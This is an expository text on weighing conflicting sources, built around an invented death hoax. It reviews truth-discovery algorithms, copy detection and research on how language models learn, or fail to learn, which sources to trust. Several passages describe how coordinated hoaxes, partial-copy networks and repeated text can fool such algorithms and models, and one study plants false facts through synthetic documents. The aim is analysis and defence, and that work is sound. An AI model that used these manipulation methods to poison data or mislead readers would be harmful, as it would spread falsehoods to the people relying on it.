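A follower can add weight by choosing whom to follow. The unfamiliar site in the earlier example was as likely to be careful as careless, and its report put the probability of Korvane's death at 15%. Suppose an editor who knows the site reprints the story without checking it. If this editor reprints 90% of stories from careful sites and 10% of stories from careless ones, the reprint raises the probability of death to 47%. The reprint is evidence about the site, even though the editor found out nothing about Korvane. Goldman's formula covers this case, because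 its second bracket is above 1 for a reader who is unsure about the site. The followers of Goldman's guru are worthless as evidence only if they would have followed a bad guru just as readily.

The philosopher Barnett proposes a test that does not depend on who influenced whom. It is whether one should have expected the sources to agree before hearing from them. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared opinion counts as only one opinion. By this test, ten newspapers that always print the same agency's bulletins count as one source, even if none of their editors has ever read the other nine papers.

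### Truth discovery

The weighted vote needs a value of p for each source, and a reader without track records doesn't have one. Computer scientists have developed algorithms that estimate the accuracy of the sources and the truth of their claims at the same time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the field as the integration of noisy information from many sources by estimating how reliable each source is. A simple version has four steps:

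1. Guess the truth in every case, for example by taking the majority answer.
2. Score each source by how often it matches those guesses.
3. Give each source a weight based on its score, and use the weighted votes to make new guesses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an influential early method of this kind in 1979. They studied cases where clinicians record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the correct one. Their method gives each possible answer a probability instead of choosing one. It also estimates a table of error rates for each clinician, showing how likely the clinician is to record each answer for each possible true answer. Such a table would suit death reports well, because a source that misses real deaths needs different treatment from one that invents them, and a single accuracy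 score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

TruthFinder, by the computer scientists Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu, applied the idea to conflicting websites. It treats a site as trustworthy if its claims are probably true, and a claim as probably true if trustworthy sites make it. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, criticise how it calculates a claim's probability, which is the probability that at least one of the sites making the claim is right. A claim made by five sites that are each right half the time would get a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, however many other sites contradict it. Yin, Han and Yu had noticed that the results were overconfident and added a factor to dampen them. In a test on online bookshops, a version of TruthFinder still estimated the shops' average accuracy at 91%, when a check against the books' covers gave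 54%.

### Eleven disputes and five sources

A small example shows what these algorithms can and can't do. Five sources, A to E, have all reported on ten earlier death rumours. A and B were right every time. C, D and E were each wrong four times, but never all three in the same case. (Each pair of them might have been wrong together twice, for example.) In the eleventh case, A and B report that Korvane is alive, while C, D and E report that she is dead.

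A plain count gives "dead" by three to two. The algorithm also starts with the majority answer, both here and in the ten earlier cases. The majority was right in all ten, because A, B and at least one other source were right each time, but the algorithm has no way to check this.

It then scores the sources over all eleven cases. If a source matches the guess in k of n cases, its estimated accuracy is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep a source with a perfect score from getting an accuracy of 1 and so an infinite weight. A and B each match the majority in ten of the eleven cases, so their estimated accuracy is 11/13 and each has a weight of log(11/2), or 1.70. C, D and E each match the majority in seven cases, the six that each got right and the eleventh, so their estimated accuracy is 8/13 and each has a weight of log(8/5), or 0.47.

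The weighted totals are 3.41 for "alive" and 1.41 for "dead", so the algorithm changes its guess about Korvane to "alive". A and B now match the guesses in all eleven cases, and each of the other sources matches in six. The totals become 4.97 and 0.46, and nothing changes after that. The algorithm used the majority in the other ten cases to learn which sources to trust, and this led it to overturn the majority in the eleventh.

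Now suppose that D and E copy everything from C. Each of the three is still wrong in four of the ten earlier cases, but they are now wrong in the same four, so the majority is wrong in those cases too. C, D and E therefore match the majority in all eleven cases, while A and B match it in only six. "Dead" wins by 7.45 to 0.31, and further rounds don't change this result. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Korvane is dead comes out at 99.9%. A plain count would have given the same wrong answer, but with less confidence.

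Finally, suppose the outcomes of the ten earlier cases are known, so the algorithm can score the sources against them. A and B were right all ten times, and the others were right six times each. "Alive" wins by 4.80 to 1.01, whether or not D and E copied from C.

| How the algorithm scores the sources | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C, D and E | Total for "alive" | Total for "dead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
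| Against the majority; errors scattered | 11/13 | 8/13 | 3.41 | 1.41 |
| Against the majority; D and E copy C | 7/13 | 12/13 | 0.31 | 7.45 |
| Against ten known outcomes | 11/12 | 7/12 | 4.80 | 1.01 |

### Catching the copiers

If copying causes the failure, an algorithm could try to detect it. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) give as one of their reasons for trying a premature obituary of Steve Jobs, the founder of Apple, which went out to thousands of corporate clients in August 2008 before its publisher retracted it. The paper compares detecting copied sources to catching cheating on a multiple-choice test. Two pupils who give the same wrong answers have probably copied, whereas two who give the same right answers may both have studied.

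Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned this idea into a calculation with Bayes' rule. For their bookshop data, they assumed that a source is wrong 20% of the time, that a copier copies 80% of its entries, and that each question has 100 possible wrong answers. Under these assumptions, each correct answer two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each wrong answer they share multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5. The algorithm then reduces a probable copier's vote but still counts it, because the copier may have found some of its entries itself.

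The researchers ran the algorithms on listings from 877 online bookshops and checked the resulting author lists against the covers of 100 books. A plain majority vote got 71% of the lists right, and weighting the shops by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%. Allowing for copying without weighting for accuracy gave 83%, and doing both gave 87%. In simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a plain vote, as in the example with D and E.

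This method works less well on death reports because the question of whether someone has died has only one wrong answer, so two independent sources that are both wrong must agree. With the other assumptions unchanged, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. But articles also give details. If two articles place Korvane's death in the same nonexistent ward of St Brannoc's Hospital, they very likely share an origin.

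Copy detection would not settle the example above either. C, D and E agree in all eleven cases, but so do A and B. If C, D and E are right, then A and B share five errors and look like copiers. Discounting both groups leaves each with roughly one vote. The method can't identify shared errors without some idea of the truth, so the researchers estimate truth and copying together in repeated rounds. That works when there are enough independent sources outside the two groups.

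Determined liars can also get around it. The researchers added false sources to a simulated set of 25 ordinary ones and counted how many it took to make the algorithm accept one false value. A thousand crude copiers failed, but six succeeded if they copied only half of their other entries and so looked independent. Four were enough if the original liar was accurate about everything else and the others copied most of its entries. The operator of a network of hoax pages could fill them with accurate news and lie about only one death.

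These algorithms also use a snapshot of facts that don't change, such as who wrote a book. For deaths they would need dates, as any track record does, and a site that is slow to update could look like one that copies old errors.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google applied truth discovery to the web. They extracted 2.8 billion facts, such as a person's nationality, and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages, meaning the probability that a fact given on a page is correct. The algorithm starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time, then alternates between estimating which facts are correct and how reliable each source is.

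The results show that a site's popularity can differ greatly from its trustworthiness. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, a Google measure based on the links between pages, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen sites with very high trust scores by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of these 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

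When the researchers replaced the starting value of 80% with an estimate based on Freebase, a large public database of facts, the error in the estimated probabilities of facts fell from 0.105 to 0.054. They measured the error as the average squared difference from the correct answers. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because those answers also came largely from Freebase.

A second source of error was Google's own software, which misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong. An algorithm that ignores this will count false claims against a site that never made them. For example, a program might read that Korvane attended her brother's funeral and record that Korvane had died. The researchers therefore estimated the programs' reliability separately from the sites'. A language model has the same problem if it misreads an article and later tries to work out which newspapers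 to trust.

The trust scores would still be risky to rely on for death reports. The score covers everything a site states, so a site could earn a high score by copying correct birthplaces and nationalities and then invent a death. The researchers suggested, as future work, restricting the score to a site's main topics. They also left the problem of detecting copying unsolved, since no existing method could search for copiers among billions of web sources.

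### "Mostly right" looks the same as "mostly wrong"

Even when two sources don't copy each other, someone who sees only how often they agree on yes-or-no questions cannot tell whether they are usually right or usually wrong. If the sources are independent and each is right 80% of the time, they are both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If each is right only 20% of the time, they agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8², which is also 0.68.

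More sources don't remove the problem. If we swap "dead" and "alive" in the supposed truths of any explanation of a set of reports, and change every source's accuracy from p to 1 − p, we get another explanation. It fits the reports exactly as well as the first if the two answers were equally likely beforehand. In the example with scattered errors, an algorithm that began by assuming that all five sources were usually wrong would follow the same steps with the answers reversed, and conclude that A and B are nearly always wrong and that Korvane is dead.

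Truth discovery algorithms start by assuming that sources are mostly right, as the Google algorithm does with its starting assumption of 80% accuracy. This is reasonable for books and nationalities, but the algorithms don't derive it from the reports. Even if it holds, sources may still be wrong about the disputed questions. The task is easier when a question has many possible answers. Sources that make unrelated mistakes rarely name the same wrong author for a book, so their agreement suggests that they are right.

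Outside knowledge about the answers also breaks the tie. One confirmed funeral is evidence against any explanation in which the sources that reported the death are always wrong. A reader who knows that very few public figures die on any given day can reject an explanation in which most of them died.

### When credibility and consensus come apart

A reader who follows the consensus picks the answer with more reports. A reader who follows credibility gives each source a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the source's accuracy, and picks the answer with the larger total, after counting copied reports only once and factoring in how likely the death was beforehand. The two readers can disagree if the minority is more accurate, if the majority consists largely of copies, or if the majority reports something very improbable. They cannot disagree if the sources are independent, equally accurate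 and better than chance, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand.

A learner who doesn't already know how much weight to give each source can work it out from the reports alone if unreliable sources make different mistakes. The majority is then right in most other cases, so agreement with it is a good measure of accuracy. The learner can discover that A and B deserve more trust, and side with them when they are outnumbered. But if the unreliable sources are in the majority and make the same mistakes, agreement only measures how closely a source follows the crowd. Weighting sources by agreement then gives the same answers as following the consensus, with more confidence. In that case the learner needs evidence beyond the count, such as known outcomes or signs of who copied whom.

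To test whether a language model has learned to count sources or to judge which are reliable, researchers have to put the reliable sources in the minority. If those sources are in the majority, the model gets the right answer either way. The model must also have had some way to learn that they were reliable.

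## What a model learns from training text that contradicts itself

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to predict billions of documents, including the Courier's and the Post's articles about Edda Korvane. The model has no list of newspapers with their track records during training. In 2023 and 2024, researchers began running controlled experiments to find out whether this training can teach a model to rely on one paper more than the other.

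### Why predicting text might teach reliability

The argument that it can has four premises.

1. Training rewards a model for predicting text well.
2. Other text tends to bear out what reliable sources report.
3. A model that absorbs reliable reports therefore predicts other text better, while absorbing unreliable reports helps less or does harm.
4. Reliable and unreliable sources often differ in ways that show in the text, such as the newspaper's name, the style or the spelling.

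If all four hold, a model gains by learning these marks of reliability and absorbing more from text that carries them.

A model can lower its average penalty by learning how often each source's reports agree with later articles. Suppose, for example, that half of all death reports come from the Courier and half from the Post, and that later articles agree with the Courier's reports 90% of the time and the Post's 60% of the time. A model that can't tell the papers apart does best by giving every report a 75% chance of agreeing with the next article, for an average penalty of 0.562. A model that uses 90% for the Courier and 60% for the Post has an average penalty of 0.499. The reduction is small, but it recurs in every later article that reveals whether the person is dead.

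The main objection is that this calculation doesn't depend on whether the person has died. If the later articles repeat a hoax, the site that started the hoax gets credit for agreeing with them. On this view, a model learns how well each source agrees with the rest of the training text, which may be wrong. Truth discovery algorithms fail for the same reason when unreliable sources make the same errors.

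The argument also has a gap, because training on a new Courier article trains the model to predict that article's words. A model can predict "died on Monday night" equally well whether it stores the death as a fact about Korvane or only as a sentence that appears in the Courier. So even a model that has learned how reliable the Courier is might not absorb more from the paper's next article.

### Random tags in place of newspapers

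Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether this happens. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the openly available Pythia family and a database of 4,000 famous people. For each person, they wrote six questions with answers, including when the person was born and died. They replaced each name with a meaningless alias, such as "xyz", and wrote definitions that linked aliases to people, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word, a random string of six characters, was a tag that represented a source.

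In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on definitions and on questions with answers, all as separate documents. Each definition carried one of two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag matched the answers, so if that tag introduced xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz described a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag contradicted the answers, so if that tag introduced abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else. Because both tags were random strings, the model could learn which was reliable only from this stage.

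In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags, and no questions. When later asked about these aliases, it answered in line with the definition more often if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up across 20 runs with different random choices. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. The model had learned, in ordinary training, which kinds of text to absorb more strongly later.

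The model predicted the words of the definitions equally well under both tags, but definitions under the reliable tag influenced its answers to other questions more.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers had expected this, because the test works only if the model has already learned certain facts, for example that Socrates did not live in Britain. They also found the effect in other language models, in an image classifier, and, more weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles. The effect therefore doesn't require earlier training on text about trustworthy sources.

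The researchers also included definitions under a third tag that the model had not seen in the first stage. When they asked directly, "What is the name of xyz?", the model did better on aliases with the unseen tag than on those with the reliable tag, which doesn't fit the other results. They could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, although that doesn't explain why it did better with the unseen tag than with the reliable one. If real training has the same effect, a model could stop discounting a hoax site once the site changes its name.

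### When a usually reliable source is wrong

Krasheninnikov's group also varied how often each tag's definitions were correct. When half of each tag's definitions were correct, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. When 95% of the reliable tag's definitions were correct and 95% of the unreliable tag's were wrong, the tag mattered more than the fit. The model absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's correct ones.

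The model defers too much to the usually reliable source here. The training text included five answers about each of these aliases, and all five contradicted the wrong definition. A careful reader would have concluded that the source had made one of its rare mistakes. In news, the equivalent would be a model that treats a respected outlet's premature report of a death as true even though its training text also contains later interviews with the person.

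The researchers have a partial explanation for implicit meta-learning. Training on a document moves the parameters in a direction that makes that document easier to predict. If a definition moves them in nearly the same direction as the matching answers, training on the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, new definitions under the reliable tag were better aligned with their answers than those under the unreliable tag. The cause of this alignment is less clear. The researchers suspected it was a side effect of updating the parameters on small batches of documents. The effect did disappear with very large batches, but the model also lost much of its general performance.

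The model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify which tag had introduced an alias. When the definitions were in the standard order, the probe did no better than chance. If the same is true of news, a model may learn less from a hoax site and still be unable to identify the source of its belief about Korvane.

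*Taken out of context* (2023) set up a similar test. Two sources made conflicting claims about what various chatbots do, and demonstrations of some of the chatbots matched one source's claims. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises this work and Krasheninnikov's as showing that models absorb more from the reliable source. It suggests that a model infers that a source is reliable because this best explains why other training text agrees with the source. This is an interpretation of the earlier results, and it doesn't show that the other text has to be true.

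### Why newspapers beat novels

Experiments with random tags show what a model can learn, but not which marks of reliability it has already picked up from ordinary text. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues looked for such marks in LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. For each person they wrote two sets of biographies that disagreed on every detail, one in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of, say, a novel. After fine-tuning the model on both sets, they checked which version of each fact it gave a higher probability.

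The model preferred the newspaper's version to the novel's in 63.9% of comparisons, and to one written like a social media post in 60.7%. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers, and the model preferred correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5% of comparisons. The results varied widely by type of fact, with newspapers preferred to novels in 80.1% of comparisons on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers. The model still preferred the newspaper's version when the researchers phrased the test sentences like a novel, so it was not just favouring facts in the style of the test. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

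These preferences could arise solely because newspapers agree with other text more often than novels do. Li and colleagues proposed that models learn which features go with agreement and favour text with those features. The preferences still look sensible, since newspapers are also more accurate than novels about birth dates.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on conflicting biographies from two groups of invented newspapers, A and B. For some people, they added biographies that named no source, some supporting group A's version and the rest supporting group B's. They tested the model on the other people, whose only biographies were one from each group. The model could prefer A's version of these people only if it had learned from the first set of people that other text usually supports A.

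When the two groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. As the supporting text shifted towards A, the model increasingly preferred A's account of the people it was tested on. The method also worked when every biography cited the same paper, "Global News", and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000.

The researchers then used the same design to test styles. Without supporting text, the model preferred newspapers to novels, as before. The preference disappeared when both styles had equal support, and it reversed when the novel's version had nine supporting texts for every one supporting the newspaper's.

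This is strong evidence for the objection. The people were fictional, so neither version was true, and a "reliable" source was only one that other text supported. The researchers wrote all the supporting texts from the same invented facts, so those texts were not independent. Fifty pages run by one hoaxer could presumably build a source's reputation in the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories could teach a model to rely on the wrong sources.

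Still, the model used what it had learned about the sources to choose between conflicting biographies of the people it was tested on. Counting those biographies would not have settled the choice, because each version appeared equally often. A truth discovery algorithm does much the same when it scores sources by their agreement with the majority. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would favor a trusted source that was outnumbered. It also used only synthetic text, and the researchers did not repeat the manipulation during a model's initial training.

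The position of the source's name matters in both studies' experiments. Li's group found that the model represented the two sets of newspapers differently when the name came at the start of the biography, but not when it came at the end. Krasheninnikov's group found no effect on direct questions when the tag came last. This is probably because these models process text from left to right, so a name at the end comes too late to affect how the model processes the claim. A model may therefore learn more from a newspaper's name above a death report than from "the Courier reported" at the end of the sentence.

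### Adding web addresses to training text

If the name at the start matters, developers could put each page's web address before its text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested a simple version of this idea in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on invented biographies and measuring how much the models could store. One eighth of the text was useful, and each fact in it appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths, which they called junk, came from biographies of 100 million people, most of whom appeared no more than once.

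Junk text in the training data cut the amount of useful knowledge a model stored by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful text alone. When the researchers put the same special token in front of every useful biography, without telling the model what the token meant, the reduction fell to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 appearances of each useful fact, the model stored as much as it had from 100 appearances without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that adding web addresses to all training text would let models learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge.

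But the junk in this experiment was hard to learn because the model seldom saw the same person twice, and it was not false. When the researchers replaced it with biographies of only 1,000 people, the repeated biographies did no harm. The token therefore marked facts worth storing because they would come up again. Popular hoaxes also come up again, so a model that learned only to tell recurring claims from rare ones might treat a hoax network that keeps repeating its claims as a good source.

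*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that adding web addresses makes initial training more efficient. A site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, worked about as well as the full address, while the ending alone worked much less well. The paper leaves the mechanism open. One of its hypotheses is that models learn to give priority to useful sources. Much of the benefit may instead come from grouping similar pages together, because labels that described only a page's topic worked about as well as addresses, and a page's topic is a weak guide to its reliability. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, describes models trained with such labels as small proofs of concept without modern fine-tuning, but predicts that more capable ones will learn relevant skills.

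### False facts from respectable institutions

*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that marks of reliability much influence what larger models learn. It examines how fine-tuning on synthetic documents can make a model accept a false fact. The researchers varied how credible the people and institutions in the documents appeared, and found no strong effect on how firmly the model accepted the fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened acceptance somewhat. Acceptance depended more on whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the false fact directly.

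This is consistent with the experiments with random tags. There, each tag had a clear record that the model could check against other training text. In *Believe It or Not*, credibility depended on how the documents described people and institutions, and the documents were written to support the same false fact. The number of agreeing documents may also have outweighed any difference in credibility, much as seven copied reports outweighed the eyewitness in the Giffords example.

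### Does the correct answer have an advantage of its own?

So far, every advantage has come from a source's record, a style or repetition. True statements might also have an advantage because they fit together, while errors often don't. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea with mathematics in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its current revision withdraws several claims from the first version.

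Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic and algebra. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format. In one set of training texts, the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced all the errors in problems of the same type. For example, the rule might be to expand a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac.

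The usual test checks whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. A model can pass this test without having learned to judge which reports are true. Suppose half of the articles about a death correctly say it happened on Monday, and the other half are split evenly among five other days. A model that merely reproduces these proportions gives Monday 50% and each other day 10%, so it passes the test whichever wrong day is used for comparison.

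Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …]

In the example, Monday's share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%. When half the training answers are correct, any model that reproduces the proportions gives the correct answer a 50% share, however many different wrong answers there are. A share above 50% means the model favours correct answers beyond their frequency in the training text.

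In a model with 86 million parameters, correct answers had a share of 59.0% against random errors, and 59.4% with a second set of training texts. The effect looked much larger on the older test, where the correct answer beat the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on the main texts, though partly because they gave some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training.

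Correct answers had no advantage over answers that followed one consistent false rule. Their share was 48.8% at 86 million parameters, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. Likewise, when Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half of the Wikipedia text, the models did not favour the true paragraphs. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem. Correct answers had a share of 55.6% against it, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

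The correct answers did worse when the consistent errors outnumbered them. A model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training text was wrong, and in 90% of pairs when 80% was wrong. A model that had learned the proportions perfectly would have preferred the false answer in every pair, so these results don't mean that the model exaggerated the majority.

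Random errors had less effect, even when they outnumbered correct answers. When the training text contained four different random errors for every correct answer, an 86-million-parameter model gave correct answers a share of 36.1%, compared with their 20% share in the training text.

### Errors that follow a pattern

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour whatever they can describe most compactly, so simpler false rules should be harder to filter out. Two experiments seemed to support this, but the effect disappeared once Krestnikov counted all the possible wrong answers. In the current revision, compactness is only a motivation for the work.

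A newer experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus some offset, and the experiments differed in how the training text chose the offset. In the simplest pattern, the last digit of one number in the problem determined it. Other patterns depended on two or three digits, or on all the numbers at once, which was too complicated for the model to learn. The results for a model with 474 million parameters were:

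| How the training text chose its wrong answers | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a pattern too complicated to learn | 54.8% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.9% |
| No wrong answers | 97.2% |

Correct answers had an advantage when the errors in the training text were random or followed a pattern the model couldn't learn, but not when they followed a simple one-digit pattern. The difference between random errors and the one-digit pattern persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. The advantage seems to come from the errors being unpredictable rather than false.

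The correct answer had an overall share of 43.4%, but its share was 65.1% when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model preferred the false answers. The model may have shifted towards the false system or just been less sure of its arithmetic, and the saved results aren't enough to tell which. The training texts for the random errors and for the one-digit pattern also used different problems. All of these models were far smaller than the ones people use to read the news, and mathematical errors may affect a model differently from false reports about people.

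### A coordinated death hoax and scattered rumours

None of these studies trained a model on death hoaxes, so applying their findings to hoaxes is an inference. Suppose a model's training text contains 20 articles in which Edda Korvane is alive and 50 that falsely report her death.

In a coordinated hoax, one operator writes all 50 articles. Each one states, in the style of a newspaper, that she died on Monday at St Brannoc's Hospital, and includes the same invented quotation from her family. The experiments suggest that this kind of falsehood is the hardest to filter out, because the articles agree with each other, state the claim directly and follow a style that models tend to favour. They also make up 71% of the reports. If the pages use new names, the model can't have learned to discount them.

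The best protection against a hoax is later text that contradicts it, such as another ten years of interviews with Korvane. A prime minister would generate that much text within days, but a retired minister might not. Coordinated hoaxes are therefore probably most dangerous for people who are famous enough to attract clicks but seldom in the news.

Now suppose that 50 people invent separate rumours. Five articles report that Korvane died in a car crash, five in a flood, five of a heart attack, and so on through ten causes of death. The most common account is that she is alive, because 20 articles give it and no more than five give any one story of her death. Krestnikov's results suggest that a model may even assign the true account a somewhat higher probability than its share of the articles, because nothing in the text predicts which story a given article will tell.

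But when a user asks only whether Korvane has died, all 50 rumours give the same answer instead of splitting between ten, and "dead" again has 71% of the articles. Scattered errors should therefore protect a model more from accepting a particular false story than from accepting the death itself. The model might wrongly say that Edda Korvane is dead and still give no definite answer when asked how she died.

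Rumours that look unrelated can also follow a pattern. The Facebook network that reused one template for many public figures changed the names but kept the plot. If a template always has actors dying in car crashes and politicians dying in hospital, a model can learn to predict the false story from the person's job. In Krestnikov's experiments, a pattern of this kind was enough to remove the correct answer's advantage.

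The template could also help a model recognise a hoax. If dozens of stories use the same words to report the deaths of celebrities who later give interviews, the model could learn to treat that wording as a sign of unreliability, much like the unreliable tag in Krasheninnikov's experiments. It might then absorb less from the next story that uses the wording, even one from a site it has never encountered. This depends on the training text also including the interviews, and on the model learning to recognise a template as readily as a tag.

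## How models choose between conflicting documents placed in front of them

When a user asks whether Edda Korvane is dead, a search may place both the Courier's and the Post's articles in the model's context. The model may have learned in training to favour text that looks like a newspaper, but neither article shows how often its publisher has been right. Researchers can study this choice closely by changing a single name in a document and measuring how the answer changes.

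### Measuring the effect of a name

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much a source's name affects a model's choice when nothing else favours either document. They took descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and altered one detail at a time to make 7,440 conflicting pairs. Because the entities were invented, models had no stored knowledge of them, and without any sources they chose the original and the altered detail about equally often. The researchers presented every description as a table so that style could not influence the choice. The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers, social media accounts and private individuals.

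In one pair, one table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other gives it as 14 August 1987. Each model had to answer A or B, and the researchers measured the probability it gave each letter. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Simply counting how often a model chose the government's table would be misleading, because many models favour whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second. The researchers therefore measured the change that the names made:

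preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | same tables without sources)

In an invented example, a model sees two conflicting tables without source names and gives the 1986 date a probability of 60% when its table comes first and 46% when it comes second. The researchers then label the 1986 table "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other with the name of a social media user. The probabilities rise to 75% and 63%, which are increases of 15 and 17 points, so the model prefers the registry over the user by an average of 16 points. The model favours the first table with or without source names, so subtracting the unlabelled probabilities from the labelled ones removes most of that effect.

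### Government, then newspapers, then individuals

All 13 models preferred a table with any kind of source to one marked "No source available". Overall, government sources ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts. The models' rankings agreed well (0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions.

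Every model also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers, so the models were not simply drawn to large numbers. Favouring popular sources could help hoax pages with many followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them conflicting documents. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models favoured the same source as they did when documents conflicted, and favoured it more strongly. In 38, they favoured the other source. A model's stated trust in a source therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will follow that source in a conflict.

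Models also distinguish between sources of the same kind. Schuster and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues (2026), who found that AI agents systematically prefer some news outlets, academic sources and online shops to others, possibly without their users' knowledge.

### Two accounts, or one table twice?

Schuster's group then tested whether several less trusted sources could outweigh a trusted one. A government agency gave one answer, and social media accounts gave the other. In the most obvious design, two accounts each had their own table with the same contents. All the models now preferred the social media answer, and their preference shifted by an average of 33.90 points from the same conflict with only one account. A shift of that size would turn a 10-point preference for the government into a preference of about 24 points for social media.

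The models may have sided with the majority, or they may have responded to the repeated text, because the second account came with a second copy of the table. The researchers used two further designs to separate these explanations. In one, a single table named both accounts, which created a majority without repeating any text. The other tested repetition alone by showing the same account's table twice.

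| Support for the social media answer | Accounts | Copies of the table | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |
| Two accounts named on one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |

Naming a second account on the same table barely changed the models' preference for the government. Showing one account's table twice shifted that preference almost as much as adding a real second account had. When the table appeared twice, attributing the copies to two accounts instead of one made a difference of less than 4 points.

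A reader who weighed the evidence would show no shift in the second row, because an exact repetition by the same account adds nothing. The shifts in the first and third rows would be equal, because in both rows two accounts agree. How large those shifts should be depends on whether the accounts are independent, which the tables do not show. The models met neither standard, because their answers depended on how often the text appeared and hardly at all on how many sources supported it.

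Repetition bias is the tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often, even when no further source supports it. It was strong enough to make most models prefer a repeated table with no source to a sourced table that appeared only once. People also find a statement more believable when they hear it a second time, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

For death reports, the finding means that someone who publishes one invented story on several pages may not need to make the pages look independent. If a search returns three of them, the repeated text could outweigh a single denial from Korvane's office. But real hoaxes often change the wording from page to page, and the tables in the experiment were identical, so the results don't show how much of the effect would remain if the text were reworded.

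### Instructions and training against repetition

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility, and not let repetition influence the choice. This moved the models back towards their original ranking of sources, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to it.

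Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. One copy, the teacher, stayed as it was. The other, the student, learned to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the teacher gave when it appeared once. The training minimised

0.2 × D(teacher, once ‖ student, once) + 0.8 × D(teacher, once ‖ student, twice)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they are the same. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table is repeated. A short final stage used the first term alone.

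The training examples covered 12 fictional entities, with only newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test covered the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media accounts as sources, so the student could not succeed by memorising names. The researchers also told the student to consider credibility during the test.

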